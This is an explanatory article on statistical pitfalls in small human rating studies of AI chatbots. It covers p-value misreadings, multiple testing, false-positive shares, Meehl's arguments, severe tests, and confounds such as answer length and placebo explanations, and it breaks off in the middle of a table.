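# Statistical pitfalls in small human rating studies of AI systems

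## What a rating study measures and what a p-value says

A human rating study is an experiment in which people read or use the output of a computer system and score it on a questionnaire. Researchers run these studies on AI systems because many qualities they care about, such as whether a chatbot's answers seem clear or trustworthy, depend on the user, and automatic scores capture them poorly. In most of these studies, one group of people sees a system with some feature, another group sees it without the feature, and the researchers test whether the average ratings differ by more than ordinary variation between people would readily produce.

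Many of the studies are small. Caine's 2016 survey of user studies at venues such as CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, found a median of 20 participants and a 75th percentile of 46, according to *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions* (2026). With so few participants, the conclusions depend heavily on statistical tests, and researchers regularly misread the p-values those tests produce.

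### The parts of a rating study

A **participant** is anyone who takes part in the study, and a **rater** is a person who scores the system's output. In most chatbot studies the participants are also the raters, but sometimes one group holds the conversations and another scores the transcripts. A **rated answer** is the output that a rating refers to, whether a single reply or a whole conversation. A **condition** is a version of the system, or of the set-up around it, that the study compares with others. An **outcome** is any quantity the researchers compare across conditions, such as rated trust.

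*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot personality, has all of these parts. The team prompted a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, varied separately to give nine conditions. Fifty-eight participants talked to all nine versions, and another 57 talked to versions with nine combinations of two kinds of empathy. Each person held 18 conversations, two per condition, and after each pair rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on trust, warmth, competence, human-likeness, engagement, empathy, similarity, usefulness and frustration. Trust was about 2.3 points higher for the most competent version than for the least competent, and 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the coldest.

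Each such question is a Likert item, which is a single statement or question with a fixed set of ordered answers. Strictly speaking, a Likert scale is a score built from several items meant to measure the same thing, though many papers use the term for any 7-point question. Items are easy to add, so a study can end up with many outcomes. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants answered eight 5-point items about a chatbot, including whether it was knowledgeable, balanced, repetitive, enjoyable and helpful. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) examined 94 CHI papers from 2024 that analysed ratings of this kind. It counted 257 tests across several groups or factors and 309 comparisons between pairs of conditions, which together come to about six per paper.

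A rating records an impression, which can depend on things other than the system. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six language models to use on three tasks. Each person first saw a web page that described the model correctly, oversold it as a more capable one, or undersold it. Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and the undersold group rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. The change in people's impressions over the session had no detectable relation to the quality of what they produced, but it was related to whether the model had met their expectations. The result about quality is less certain because the quality scores came from another language model, GPT-5, and human raters checked only a subset of the work. Even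 so, the study gives good reason to treat a 6 for usefulness as evidence that someone found the system useful, without assuming that it helped them.

### The vocabulary of the test

The **null hypothesis** is a test's starting assumption, usually that the conditions have the same average rating in the population that the participants represent. The **p-value** is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions are true. Researchers call a result significant if its p-value is at or below the **significance threshold**, a cut-off that they should set in advance and that is nearly always 0.05.

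A **false positive** is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. With a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of sound tests of true null hypotheses produce one. A **false negative** is a non-significant result when a difference exists. **Power** is the probability of a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists, so a study with 80% power for an effect would miss it one time in five.

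An **effect size** expresses how large a difference is, either in rating points or in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. An effect size in standard deviations, called Cohen's d, can be compared between studies with different questionnaires, and by convention a d of 0.5 counts as medium. Studies with small groups have little power to detect effects of that size. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compares two database interfaces with ten people on each, and reports that detecting a medium effect with 80% power would take about 64 people per group.

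A **confidence interval** is a range of effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% interval contains every size that a test at the 0.05 threshold would not reject. If researchers computed such intervals in a long run of studies whose assumptions all held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes this long run, not the probability that any particular published interval contains the true value.

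### An invented example: the assistant that states its uncertainty

In an invented study, a team compares two versions of an AI assistant, one of which tells users how sure it is of its answers. The team thinks people trust this version more because they see it as honest. It recruits 40 people and assigns 20 at random to each version. Each person rates one conversation on twelve 7-point items. The answers from the version that states its confidence are also 40% longer.

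The team runs one test per item and gets these p-values:

| Below 0.05 | p-value | Above 0.05 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 0.002 | Competence | 0.12 |
| Detail | 0.0044 | Perceived honesty | 0.21 |
| Politeness | 0.011 | Enjoyment | 0.35 |
| Clarity | 0.015 | Perceived accuracy | 0.48 |
| Trust | 0.034 | Creativity | 0.66 |
| Would use again | 0.046 | Safety | 0.91 |

All six differences below 0.05 favour the uncertain version.

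On trust, the item that the team cares about most, the uncertain version scores 0.97 points higher (0.974 before rounding), with a standard deviation of 1.4. An ordinary t-test divides this difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample. With 20 people per group, the standard error is 1.4 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.44, so t = 2.20. With 38 degrees of freedom (40 people minus the two estimated group averages), the p-value is 0.034. The standardised effect is 0.974 / 1.4 = 0.70, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.08 to 1.87 points. These calculations treat the steps from 1 to 7 as equal, although the answers only have an order.

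### What p = 0.034 means

The p-value of 0.034 describes only what would happen if the two versions had the same average trust rating in the whole population and the t-test's other assumptions held. If the team then repeated the study many times with new people, 3.4% of the repetitions would show a difference at least this large, relative to its standard error, in either direction.

Greenland and colleagues define the p-value as a check on the entire statistical model, of which the null hypothesis is only one part. In the example, "everything else" includes random assignment, ratings that people gave independently of one another, and a similar spread of ratings in both groups. It also includes the assumption that the team did not select the trust result for its small p-value. A low p-value means that the data fit the model as a whole poorly, but it does not identify which part is wrong. If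 the team looked through the twelve results and then built its paper around trust, the last assumption fails, and 0.034 can no longer be interpreted in the usual way. Corrections for multiple tests address part of this problem.

In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued a statement on how to use p-values, its first position on a specific matter of statistical practice (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). The association's board had grown worried that universities taught the 0.05 threshold because journals used it, while researchers used it because universities had taught it. More than two dozen experts with differing views agreed to help. The drafting was longer and more contentious than expected, though Wasserstein and Lazar say that nothing in the resulting six principles was new. Under the first principle, a p-value can indicate how incompatible the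 data are with a specified model. The other five mostly limit what anyone may conclude from it.

The most common mistake is to read 0.034 as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the difference. The association rejects both readings. The calculation assumes that only chance is at work, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. For example, six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. Someone who takes a coin from their pocket and throws six heads in a row therefore has a p-value of about 0.03 against its being fair. It would be wrong to call the coin 97% likely to be rigged, because almost all pocket coins are fair. The probability of a hypothesis after a study depends partly on how plausible it was before, which the p-value does not take into account.

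Greenland and colleagues point out that even if the true difference were exactly the one observed, a repeat of the study with the same design would have a 50% chance of giving a larger p-value. A p-value of 0.034 therefore does not mean that a repeat would succeed 96.6% of the time.

Many professional researchers make these mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals and found misunderstandings in every group. The psychologist Michael Oakes devised one of the most influential quizzes in 1986. It describes an experiment much like the invented one, with two groups of 20 and a t-test that gives p = 0.01, and offers six statements about what follows, all of them false. Haller and Krauss later gave the quiz to members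 of German psychology departments. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, report that only 6 of the 30 professors and lecturers who taught statistics, 4 of the 39 who did not, and none of the 44 students marked every statement false. There is little doubt that the errors are common, but some quizzes in the wider literature had ambiguous questions or no correct option, and the samples differ too much to support a general error rate.

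A p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect either. The team has to judge those from its estimate and interval, and the interval is wide. It runs from 0.08 points, which is too small to matter in practice, to 1.87 points, which is nearly a third of the distance from 1 to 7. Other values also fit the ratings as poorly as the null hypothesis does. A true difference of 1.95 points, for example, is as far from the observed 0.97 as a true difference of zero, so both have a p-value of 0.034.

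Another of the association's principles is not to base a conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. In the example, the p-values for "would use again" (0.046) and competence (0.12) fall on opposite sides of 0.05, but this does not show that the first effect is real and the second is absent. Nor does the p-value of 0.21 for perceived honesty show that people found the two versions equally honest, because many differences other than zero would also fit those ratings.

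The 0.05 threshold strongly influences how people interpret results, even when it is irrelevant. McShane and Gal showed researchers a summary of a study in which one group of cancer patients lived 8.2 months on average and another 7.5, and asked which group in the study had lived longer on average. The p-value doesn't affect the answer, yet researchers were much more likely to answer correctly when it was below 0.05. McShane and colleagues later asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude this question and two related ones. The models' answers also depended on whether the p-value was below 0.05, and adding the association's principles to the prompt did not fix this.

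The association considers a p-value near 0.05, such as 0.034, only weak evidence against the null hypothesis when taken by itself. The drafters argued at some length over that wording because statisticians disagree about how to judge the strength of evidence. Some compare p-values with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, and conclude that p-values exaggerate the evidence. Others, as Greenland and colleagues explain, do not accept Bayes factors as the standard and see no exaggeration. Neither group would treat a single p-value of 0.034 as settling whether the uncertain version earns more trust.

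The association's remaining principle is that researchers should report fully, disclosing how many hypotheses they explored, which analyses they ran and every p-value they computed. P-values are nearly uninterpretable when they are reported selectively. For example, a paper that reported only the left half of the table above would appear to show consistent success.

### Questions the example raises

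The team claims that people trust the uncertain version more because it seems honest. Even with all twelve results reported, the trust rating bears only on whether people trust that version more, not on why. They may trust it more, but perceived honesty is among the items that show no clear difference. The smallest p-values are for thoroughness and detail, which longer answers would be expected to improve. The uncertain version was 40% longer, and the extra text alone might have raised trust.

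In a real study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ruled out much of that second possibility. They randomly assigned 192 people to see medical answers with no sign of uncertainty or with one of three uncertainty displays, and kept the content of the answers the same. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, whereas a score for the whole answer, or for each step of its reasoning, left agreement unchanged and lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The invented team's result might therefore not hold for another way of stating uncertainty.

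Other questions are about the numbers. How many of the six significant results would remain significant after a correction for twelve tests, and do all twelve belong in the same correction? Are 20 people per version enough to reliably estimate a 0.97-point difference, or to rule out a difference in perceived honesty? Is it sound to test averages of answers on a 7-point scale? Which of the twelve items, if any, did the team name as its test before seeing the data?

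## Why a significant difference does not confirm the hypothesis behind it

The invented team expected higher trust ratings for the uncertain version and found them, so it would probably report that its hypothesis is confirmed. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. If people trust the uncertain version more because it seems honest, its trust ratings will be higher.
2. Its trust ratings are higher.
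3. Therefore, people trust the uncertain version more because it seems honest.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, for instance if people trusted the version because its answers were longer. Logicians call the mistake of drawing it anyway affirming the consequent (the consequent is the "then" part of an if-then statement). By the same reasoning, a wet street would prove that it rained last night, even if a street-cleaning lorry had just gone past.

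The argument would be valid if the first premise were that trust ratings will be higher *only* if the version seems honest. That premise is indefensible because too many other things affect trust ratings. The team can instead test a prediction that follows from its hypothesis but not from rival ones. If honesty explains the difference, the uncertain version should still get higher trust ratings when both versions give answers of equal length. If length explains it, the difference should disappear. A difference in that study would count against length, but it would not rule out politeness, which people also rated higher.

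The second premise needs support too. The team observed only that 20 people gave higher ratings than 20 other people did, and it used the p-value to infer that the same would hold in the population. It must also infer the reason for the population difference, and the t-test does not help with that.

### Statistical and substantive hypotheses

A **statistical hypothesis** is a claim about a population quantity, such as that mean trust is higher for one version than for the other. A **substantive hypothesis** is the claim about the world that the study is meant to test, including the reason for the effect. The psychologist Robert Bolles devoted a paper to the difference in 1962. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, complained that researchers who know the distinction well still lose sight of it. They see p < 0.001 and feel as if this gave their theory 99.9% support.

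A theory can remain almost untested even when the p-value is extremely small. In *Our statistics don't suck, our theories do* (grasshoppermouse, 2018), a researcher looks back at an experiment in which people offered each other money, with or without a description that framed the situation. The framing changed the average offer by about two standard deviations, with p = 1.8 × 10⁻³¹. The researcher still considers this a weak test, because the theory made a much more specific prediction, that people would offer what they themselves considered fair. Participants had reported what they thought a fair offer was, so the theory could be put to a much harder test by checking whether their actual offers matched those amounts.

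How much the distinction matters depends on what the researchers want to know. A company choosing which version of its assistant to release may care only about which one users trust more. It can stop at the statistical hypothesis, because it will release the longer answers and the statements of uncertainty together. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, aims his criticism at tests of explanations and exempts most practical questions of this kind. The invented team, however, is offering an explanation. If that explanation is wrong, a designer who adds statements of uncertainty to short answers may not increase users' trust.

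### What share of significant differences are real

The statistical hypothesis can itself be false after a significant result. How often this happens depends on how many of the effects that researchers test are real. Suppose they test 1,000 possible effects, of which one in five is real, with 34% power and a threshold of 0.05:

| | Real effect | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 68 | 40 | 108 |
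| Not significant | 132 | 760 | 892 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 significant results, 68 (63%) are real effects and 40 (37%) are false positives. Those 40 are 5% of the 800 tests where there was no effect to find, as the 5% threshold implies, but they are 37% of the tests that came out significant.

Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave the general formula in 2005. He called the share of significant findings that are true the positive predictive value, or PPV:

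PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Here 1 − β is the power, α is the threshold, and R is the ratio of real effects to absent ones. If there is one real effect for every four absent ones, R is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.085 / 0.135 = 0.63.

The 34% is also the power of the invented study to detect a medium effect of half a standard deviation with 20 people per version. If one in five ideas like the team's raised trust by that much, and the rest did nothing, about 63% of significant trust results from studies of this size would be real. That is an average over all significant results, and those with p-values just under 0.05, such as 0.034, are real less often. The calculation also assumes one planned test per effect, but the team ran twelve.

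Ioannidis concluded that in most fields it is hard to get the percentage of significant results that reflect real effects above 50%. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputes this in *Ioannidis 2005 was wrong* (2019). They agree on the arithmetic, in which the percentage depends on how many of the tested effects are real. Whatever the power, it ranges from 0% if none are real to 100% if all are. With 34% power, it is 87% when half of the tested effects are real and falls below 50% only when fewer than about 13% are. How many tested effects are real in rating studies of AI systems is hard to estimate, since many ideas that fail are never published. The false positive share of 63% is therefore best treated as an illustration of how far that share can be from 5%, not as an estimate for any particular study.

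Many researchers now ask language models to interpret their results, but this does not necessarily prevent the error of treating "significant" as "real". In 2024, McShane and colleagues put questions to twelve models, 100 times at each p-value. In one question, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the model had to say whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on A. According to Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), the models almost always chose A when the p-value was 0.049 and very rarely when it was 0.051.

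P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 provide practically the same evidence. If all sizes of difference were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A is better would be 97.55% with the first and 97.45% with the second. One small model, Claude 3 Haiku, handled this question well until the researchers added the American Statistical Association's advice to the prompt. It then also treated 0.05 as a dividing line. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025 that reasons before it answers, did the same without the advice. These models are all old now, and the results may not hold for current ones. A researcher who relies on a newer model can test it by asking the same question with both p-values.

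### Meehl's argument about worthless theories

The 1,000-effect calculation assumes that most of the tested effects are exactly zero. Meehl thought that exact zeros hardly ever occur in psychology. His example used two seemingly unrelated variables, the religion of a child's father and the speed at which the child names colours. Religion is correlated with social class, and class is correlated with vocabulary and the wish to please teachers, so the average speed will differ at least slightly between denominations. With enough children, a test will detect the difference, and only its direction is uncertain in advance.

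Meehl imagined two urns, one full of psychological theories and the other full of experiments. Someone draws one of each at random and arbitrarily declares that the theory predicts a higher score in the experimental group. This prediction is right half the time, because nearly every experiment has some true difference between its groups, and half of those differences go each way. As power approaches 100%, the chance of a significant result in the predicted direction therefore approaches one half, even for a theory with no merit. Meehl compared this to a theory of the weather that correctly forecasts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

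This argument implies that larger samples and better measurements make it easier for a psychological theory to pass its test, whereas in physics they make it harder. Meehl called this contrast a paradox. It arises because a physical theory usually predicts a particular value, and more precise measurement can detect smaller departures from that value. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman says he read Meehl's 1967 paper many times without noticing this point, although Meehl put it in italics in the first paragraph.

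In a small rating study, the risk that background differences will produce false support for a theory depends on how large they are. Suppose they always create a true difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, in a random direction. With 20 people per version, a study testing a worthless theory would find a significant difference in the predicted direction about 3% of the time, barely more than the 2.5% expected if the true difference were zero. This rises to about 8% with 200 people per version and 44% with 2,000. Background differences this small are therefore mainly a problem for large studies.

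Larger background correlations matter at ordinary sample sizes. In 1990 Meehl worked through a case with an average background correlation of 0.30. If researchers split people into a high and a low group on one trait, the groups differ by about half a standard deviation on an arbitrary second trait. With 37 people per group, which was typical of the journals he looked at, a one-sided test in the correct direction detects that difference about 64% of the time. If a worthless theory's predicted direction is random, the test gives a significant result in that direction half as often, or about one time in three.

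#### How large background correlations are

There is good evidence that such correlations are widespread. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken examined questionnaires that 57,000 Minnesota high school students completed in 1966. They compared 45 variables, including birth order, religion, hobbies and career plans, and found a statistically significant relation in 92% of the 990 pairs. In another data set, with about 25,000 people of each sex, men and women differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire.

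Sampling error does not explain these results. In *Everything Is Correlated*, Gwern simulated 1,000 unrelated variables with 1,000 observations each, and only 0.2% of the pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.1.

The size of the correlations is much less certain. Meehl reported typical values of 0.35 to 0.40 between the scales of that personality questionnaire, but scales from one questionnaire tend to correlate partly because people answer them in the same way. He also conceded that nobody had accurate figures for the average correlation in a given field. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* found a median correlation of only 0.13 across 198 pairs of measures from different mental tasks.

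Psychologists call this background the "crud factor". Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, review how researchers have used the term and find widespread confusion about what it means, including whether anyone can prove it exists or estimate its size. They warn that this confusion gives researchers a convenient excuse to dismiss small results they dislike. Meehl insisted that the background correlations were real and had real causes. His concern was that they would support almost any theory. The study of mental tasks illustrates the confusion by instead describing the crud factor as the idea that correlations below 0.20 are only noise.

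#### Whether the argument applies to experiments

Most of this evidence comes from studies that compare people as they are. The invented team assigned people to versions at random, so traits such as religion and vocabulary differ between its groups only by chance, which the p-value takes into account. In 1967 Meehl thought his argument was weaker for true experiments but still strong, because almost any treatment has some effect on attention, mood or effort. By 1990 he exempted pure experiments, although Lykken and several of their students thought this too generous. He did not exempt experiments whose conclusion depends on a trait participants already have. His argument would therefore apply to a claim that uncertainty statements raise trust mainly among anxious users, even with random assignment.

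Large experiments since then mostly support the exemption. Lakens's *Asking Statistical Questions* collects several in which many laboratories jointly repeated a published study. One tested whether people find cartoons funnier while using the muscles involved in smiling. With 1,894 participants, the difference in ratings was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.16. Another tested whether reading hostile words makes people rate someone's ambiguous behaviour as more hostile. It found a significant difference of 0.08 points, which the researchers considered too small to be of practical use. If nearly every treatment had a noticeable effect on ratings, studies of this size should have found larger differences.

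Random assignment does not remove another kind of systematic error: the treatment may change more than the researchers intended. Lakens mentions that participants in one condition might read more words than those in the other, which happened in the invented study. If the extra length alone raised trust by half a standard deviation, the team would get a significant result in the predicted direction about 34% of the time, even if honesty had no effect. The urn argument depends on background differences being as likely to hurt a theory as to help it, but here the error always favours the team's hypothesis.

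### When two explanations predict the same result

**Bayes' rule** shows how much a result should change anyone's view of two competing explanations. The odds after the result are the odds before it, multiplied by a ratio that compares how probable each explanation made the result:

odds after = odds before × P(result if honesty is the reason) / P(result if length is the reason)

Suppose the team considers honesty and length equally likely explanations at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that either would produce a significant rise in trust 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so the odds are still 1 to 1 after the study. If both explanations predict the same distribution of trust ratings, a smaller p-value would not change this, because the ratio is 1 for every possible trust result. Even a result with p = 0.00001 would be strong evidence that trust rose but no evidence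 about whether honesty or length caused the rise.

If the difference in trust has a 63% chance of being real, as calculated earlier, and honesty and length are the only possible causes and equally likely, the chance that honesty raised trust is about 31%. The inputs are invented, but they show how the proposed explanation can be more likely false than true even after a significant result.

The thoroughness ratings have the smallest p-value, but they support the length explanation less than they seem to. The answers were 40% longer, so people would probably have rated them as more thorough whether or not length caused the rise in trust.

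Perceived honesty is more useful to measure, because the explanations predict different ratings for it. If people trust the uncertain version because it seems honest, they should rate it as more honest. Meehl stressed that a failed prediction can logically refute a theory, while a successful one cannot prove it. If the theory implies that the rating will rise, and the rating does not rise, then the theory is false.

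In practice the inference is less certain, because no theory yields a prediction by itself. Meehl points out that researchers always rely on further assumptions, such as that their questionnaire measures what they think it does. Here, the prediction assumes that people noticed the statements of uncertainty and that the honesty item captures the kind of honesty that leads to trust. If the rating doesn't rise, the theory may still be right and one of these assumptions wrong.

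The study also had little power to detect a rise in perceived honesty, so the missing rise counts only slightly against the team's explanation. Meehl compared such studies to a chemist who tests for acid with a jar of papers, 40% of which give the wrong answer. Even if every sample were acid, the chemist would count 40 failures in 100. The team's test is worse, because a study of this size would miss a rise of half a standard deviation 66% of the time. If length was the reason for the trust and perceived honesty did not change, the result would be non-significant 95% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.66 / 0.95 = 0.69, which lowers the probability that honesty is the reason from 50% to 41%. With enough people for 90% power, the same non-significant result would have lowered it to about 10%. The 41% and 10% figures treat the trust and honesty ratings as unrelated, although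 the same people gave both.

### Predictions that could easily have failed

Defenders of significance tests can accept most of these criticisms, because they do not think that every significant result supports a theory. The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes a stricter standard, which Lakens adopts. A claim has passed a **severe test** if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in it. If trust was the team's one planned outcome, their study was a reasonable test of the claim that trust rose, because without a true rise it would probably have found no significant difference. It was a poor test of the claim that honesty caused the rise, because the ratings could have been the same if the longer answers had caused it instead.

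A more specific prediction makes a test more severe. Meehl later extended his weather example to show this. A theory earns little credit for predicting some rain in April, more for correctly naming the seven days on which it will rain, and much more for also getting the amounts right. An ordinary two-sided test is close to predicting "some rain", because any true difference other than exactly zero counts as a success. Predicting the direction of the difference rules out half of the possibilities.

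Lakens (2018), in *Strong versus Weak Hypothesis Tests*, illustrates a stricter approach with an invented example that uses 7-point ratings. A theory predicts a difference of between 0.1 and 0.6 points. With 254 people in each group, the averages are 5.25 and 4.87, a difference of 0.38. The researcher runs one test of whether the difference is above 0.1 and another of whether it is below 0.6. Both are significant (the larger p-value is 0.009), so the data support the whole predicted range, not just a difference above zero.

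The invented team could not have run a useful test of this kind. Its trust ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, more than in Lakens's example. With that spread and 20 people per version, the method can't confirm any predicted range narrower than about 1.5 points, a quarter of the distance from 1 to 7. Researchers also disagree about whether psychological theories can supply such ranges. Lakens wants researchers to work towards them but accepts ordinary tests in the early stages of a subject. Gelman doubts that theories as precise as those in physics will work in psychology, because too much is going on in a person's head. He would rather researchers built imperfect models and kept improving them.

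A prediction does not need to be numerically precise to be risky. Meehl defended the ordinary tests from his early research on rats in mazes, because one theory predicted that the rats would learn something and its rival predicted that they would learn nothing. The rival theory predicted the null hypothesis, so rejecting it counted against a view that people held. Trott, in *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, makes the same point with a hypothetical experiment on whether an anvil breaks more glasses than a feather. The result would be highly significant but would teach nothing, because no one believes the null hypothesis.

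If the team ran a study with answers of equal length, the length explanation would predict no difference in trust, which is the null hypothesis. Suppose the study were large enough to have an 80% chance of finding a significant rise in trust if the honesty explanation were true, and a 5% chance if the length explanation were true. A significant rise would then multiply the odds of honesty over length by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, raising the probability of honesty from 50% to 94% if the two explanations started out equally likely. The t-test would be the same as before, and the p-value might be too.

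A severe test also requires that the researchers could not adjust the prediction to fit the data. Rubin (2025) summarises Mayo's view that selective reporting and searching through results make a test less severe because they make a false claim more likely to pass. If the team chose trust as its main outcome, or honesty as the reason, only after seeing the twelve p-values, the trust result could hardly have gone against its hypothesis.

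## How to test the reason people rate one system higher

The invented team assigned people to its two versions at random, so it has some reason to think that the version that stated uncertainty raised trust. But that version also gave longer answers, so the team cannot tell whether the stated uncertainty, the length, or both raised trust. Length is a **confound**, a second difference between the conditions that could produce the same effect. Recruiting more people would not remove it, because the answers that stated uncertainty would still be longer.

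To find the **mechanism**, the process by which a change to the system alters people's ratings, the team has to change the parts separately.

### Answer length

Length is an obvious confound in one of the best-known rating studies of a chatbot. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on Reddit and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Health professionals compared the two answers without knowing who had written which, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 comparisons. On 5-point scales, the chatbot averaged 4.13 for quality and the physicians 3.26. For empathy, the chatbot averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words, and the physicians' averaged 52.

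One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded like they would be fine, told them to flush the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot expressed sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, and described when to see a doctor, but didn't give the number. Every evaluator preferred the chatbot's answer. It was kinder, more detailed and much longer, and we can't tell from the votes which of these differences led evaluators to prefer it.

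Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy. When they looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0%. This large drop doesn't show how much length contributed to the preference. The shortest answers in that quarter had only about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's answers had 168 or more, so the lengths still differed greatly. Physicians who wrote more may also have taken more care, which could explain part of the drop.

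Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, tried to remove the difference in advance. They told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the physicians' average, and cancer specialists rated the results:

| | Average words | Quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 3.17 |
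| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 3.62 |

GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers were close to the length limit and still scored higher than the physicians' answers, so a difference in average length probably does not explain the whole gap. But matching only the average length is a weak control. Judging by the confidence intervals, the physicians' answers varied in length more than five times as much as GPT-3.5's, so many of them must have been much shorter than GPT-3.5's. Claude's answers exceeded the limit and got the highest scores, which could be due to their length or to Claude being a different model.

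Length is not always strongly related to ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found a correlation of 0.159 between human scores and length among 300 short replies from GPT-2, an early language model, or about 2.5% of the variation in scores. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and clinicians' replies 254. Longer replies from clinicians got higher satisfaction ratings, with a standardised slope of 0.23. The slope for AI replies was 0.10 and not significant. A rough test of the difference between the two slopes gives a p-value of about 0.2, so these results do not show that length matters only for human writers.

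Some researchers match answers after generating them. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared two methods for answering questions from retrieved documents, with language models as judges instead of people. The researchers had preregistered a check, which means they recorded it publicly before seeing the data. If one method won mostly because its answers were longer, its lead should shrink among pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 200 characters. On computer science questions, its win rate fell from 57.4% to 50.0%, which is no lead. On materials science questions, it fell only from 58.9% to 56.1%. The check is a good one because the prediction could have failed, but the interval around the 50.0% runs from 39.8% to 60.4%, so it does not exclude the original 57.4%.

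Answers described as "matched" in length can still differ considerably. In *SyRuP* (2026), which tests a method for making language models follow their instructions, human raters compared 40 pairs of answers of similar length, but the longer answer could have up to 1.55 times as many words as the shorter. The invented team's two versions, with a ratio of 1.4, would count as matched under that rule. The raters also saw only pairs in which a language model had already preferred the new method, so their votes don't measure how often people would prefer it in general.

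Combining many studies does not solve the problem either. The meta-analysis *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* puts AI's advantage over physicians in rated empathy at about one standard deviation. It suggests that the models have learned empathetic phrasing from human conversations and never run short of time or energy. That may be right, but if the AI replies were longer in most of the studies, pooling them gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of length and the other differences between the replies.

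### Explanations with nothing in them

Drug trials give one group a pill with no active ingredient, because taking any pill can make people feel better. Studies of AI explanations need a similar control, since people may trust a system more merely because it gives a reason.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a diet app and 30 people. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and how certain it was. Two of the people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty ones and all ten who saw real ones. The app also recommended a salad to a user who disliked salad. Nobody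 in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

The empty explanations produced most of the rise in agreement from two people to ten. Without the group that received them, the researchers could easily have credited the whole rise to the content of the explanations. Content may still have some effect. Six people strongly agreed after real explanations and three after empty ones, but groups of ten are too small to tell whether that difference is real. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests for this reason, and they recommend an empty explanation as a standard comparison.

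An empty explanation can itself have effects. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that weak explanations made people underestimate the accuracy of an image-recognition system. If people trust a system more with a real explanation than with an empty one, the real one may have raised trust or the empty one may have lowered it. Researchers can tell these apart by including a group that gets no explanation.

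### Who wrote a reply and who people think wrote it

When people know that a reply came from an AI, their rating reflects both the text and their opinion of AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied the source of a message and its label separately. AI messages made people feel more heard than human messages, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that the two effects roughly cancelled out, since AI and human replies with accurate labels made people feel equally heard. A study that used only accurate labels would have missed both effects.

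Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, did the same with 65 of the questions from Ayers and colleagues. Each participant read one answer, by a chatbot or a physician, with a random statement about which of the two had written it. The average trust ratings, out of 5, were:

| Actual author | Told "chatbot" | Told "physician" |
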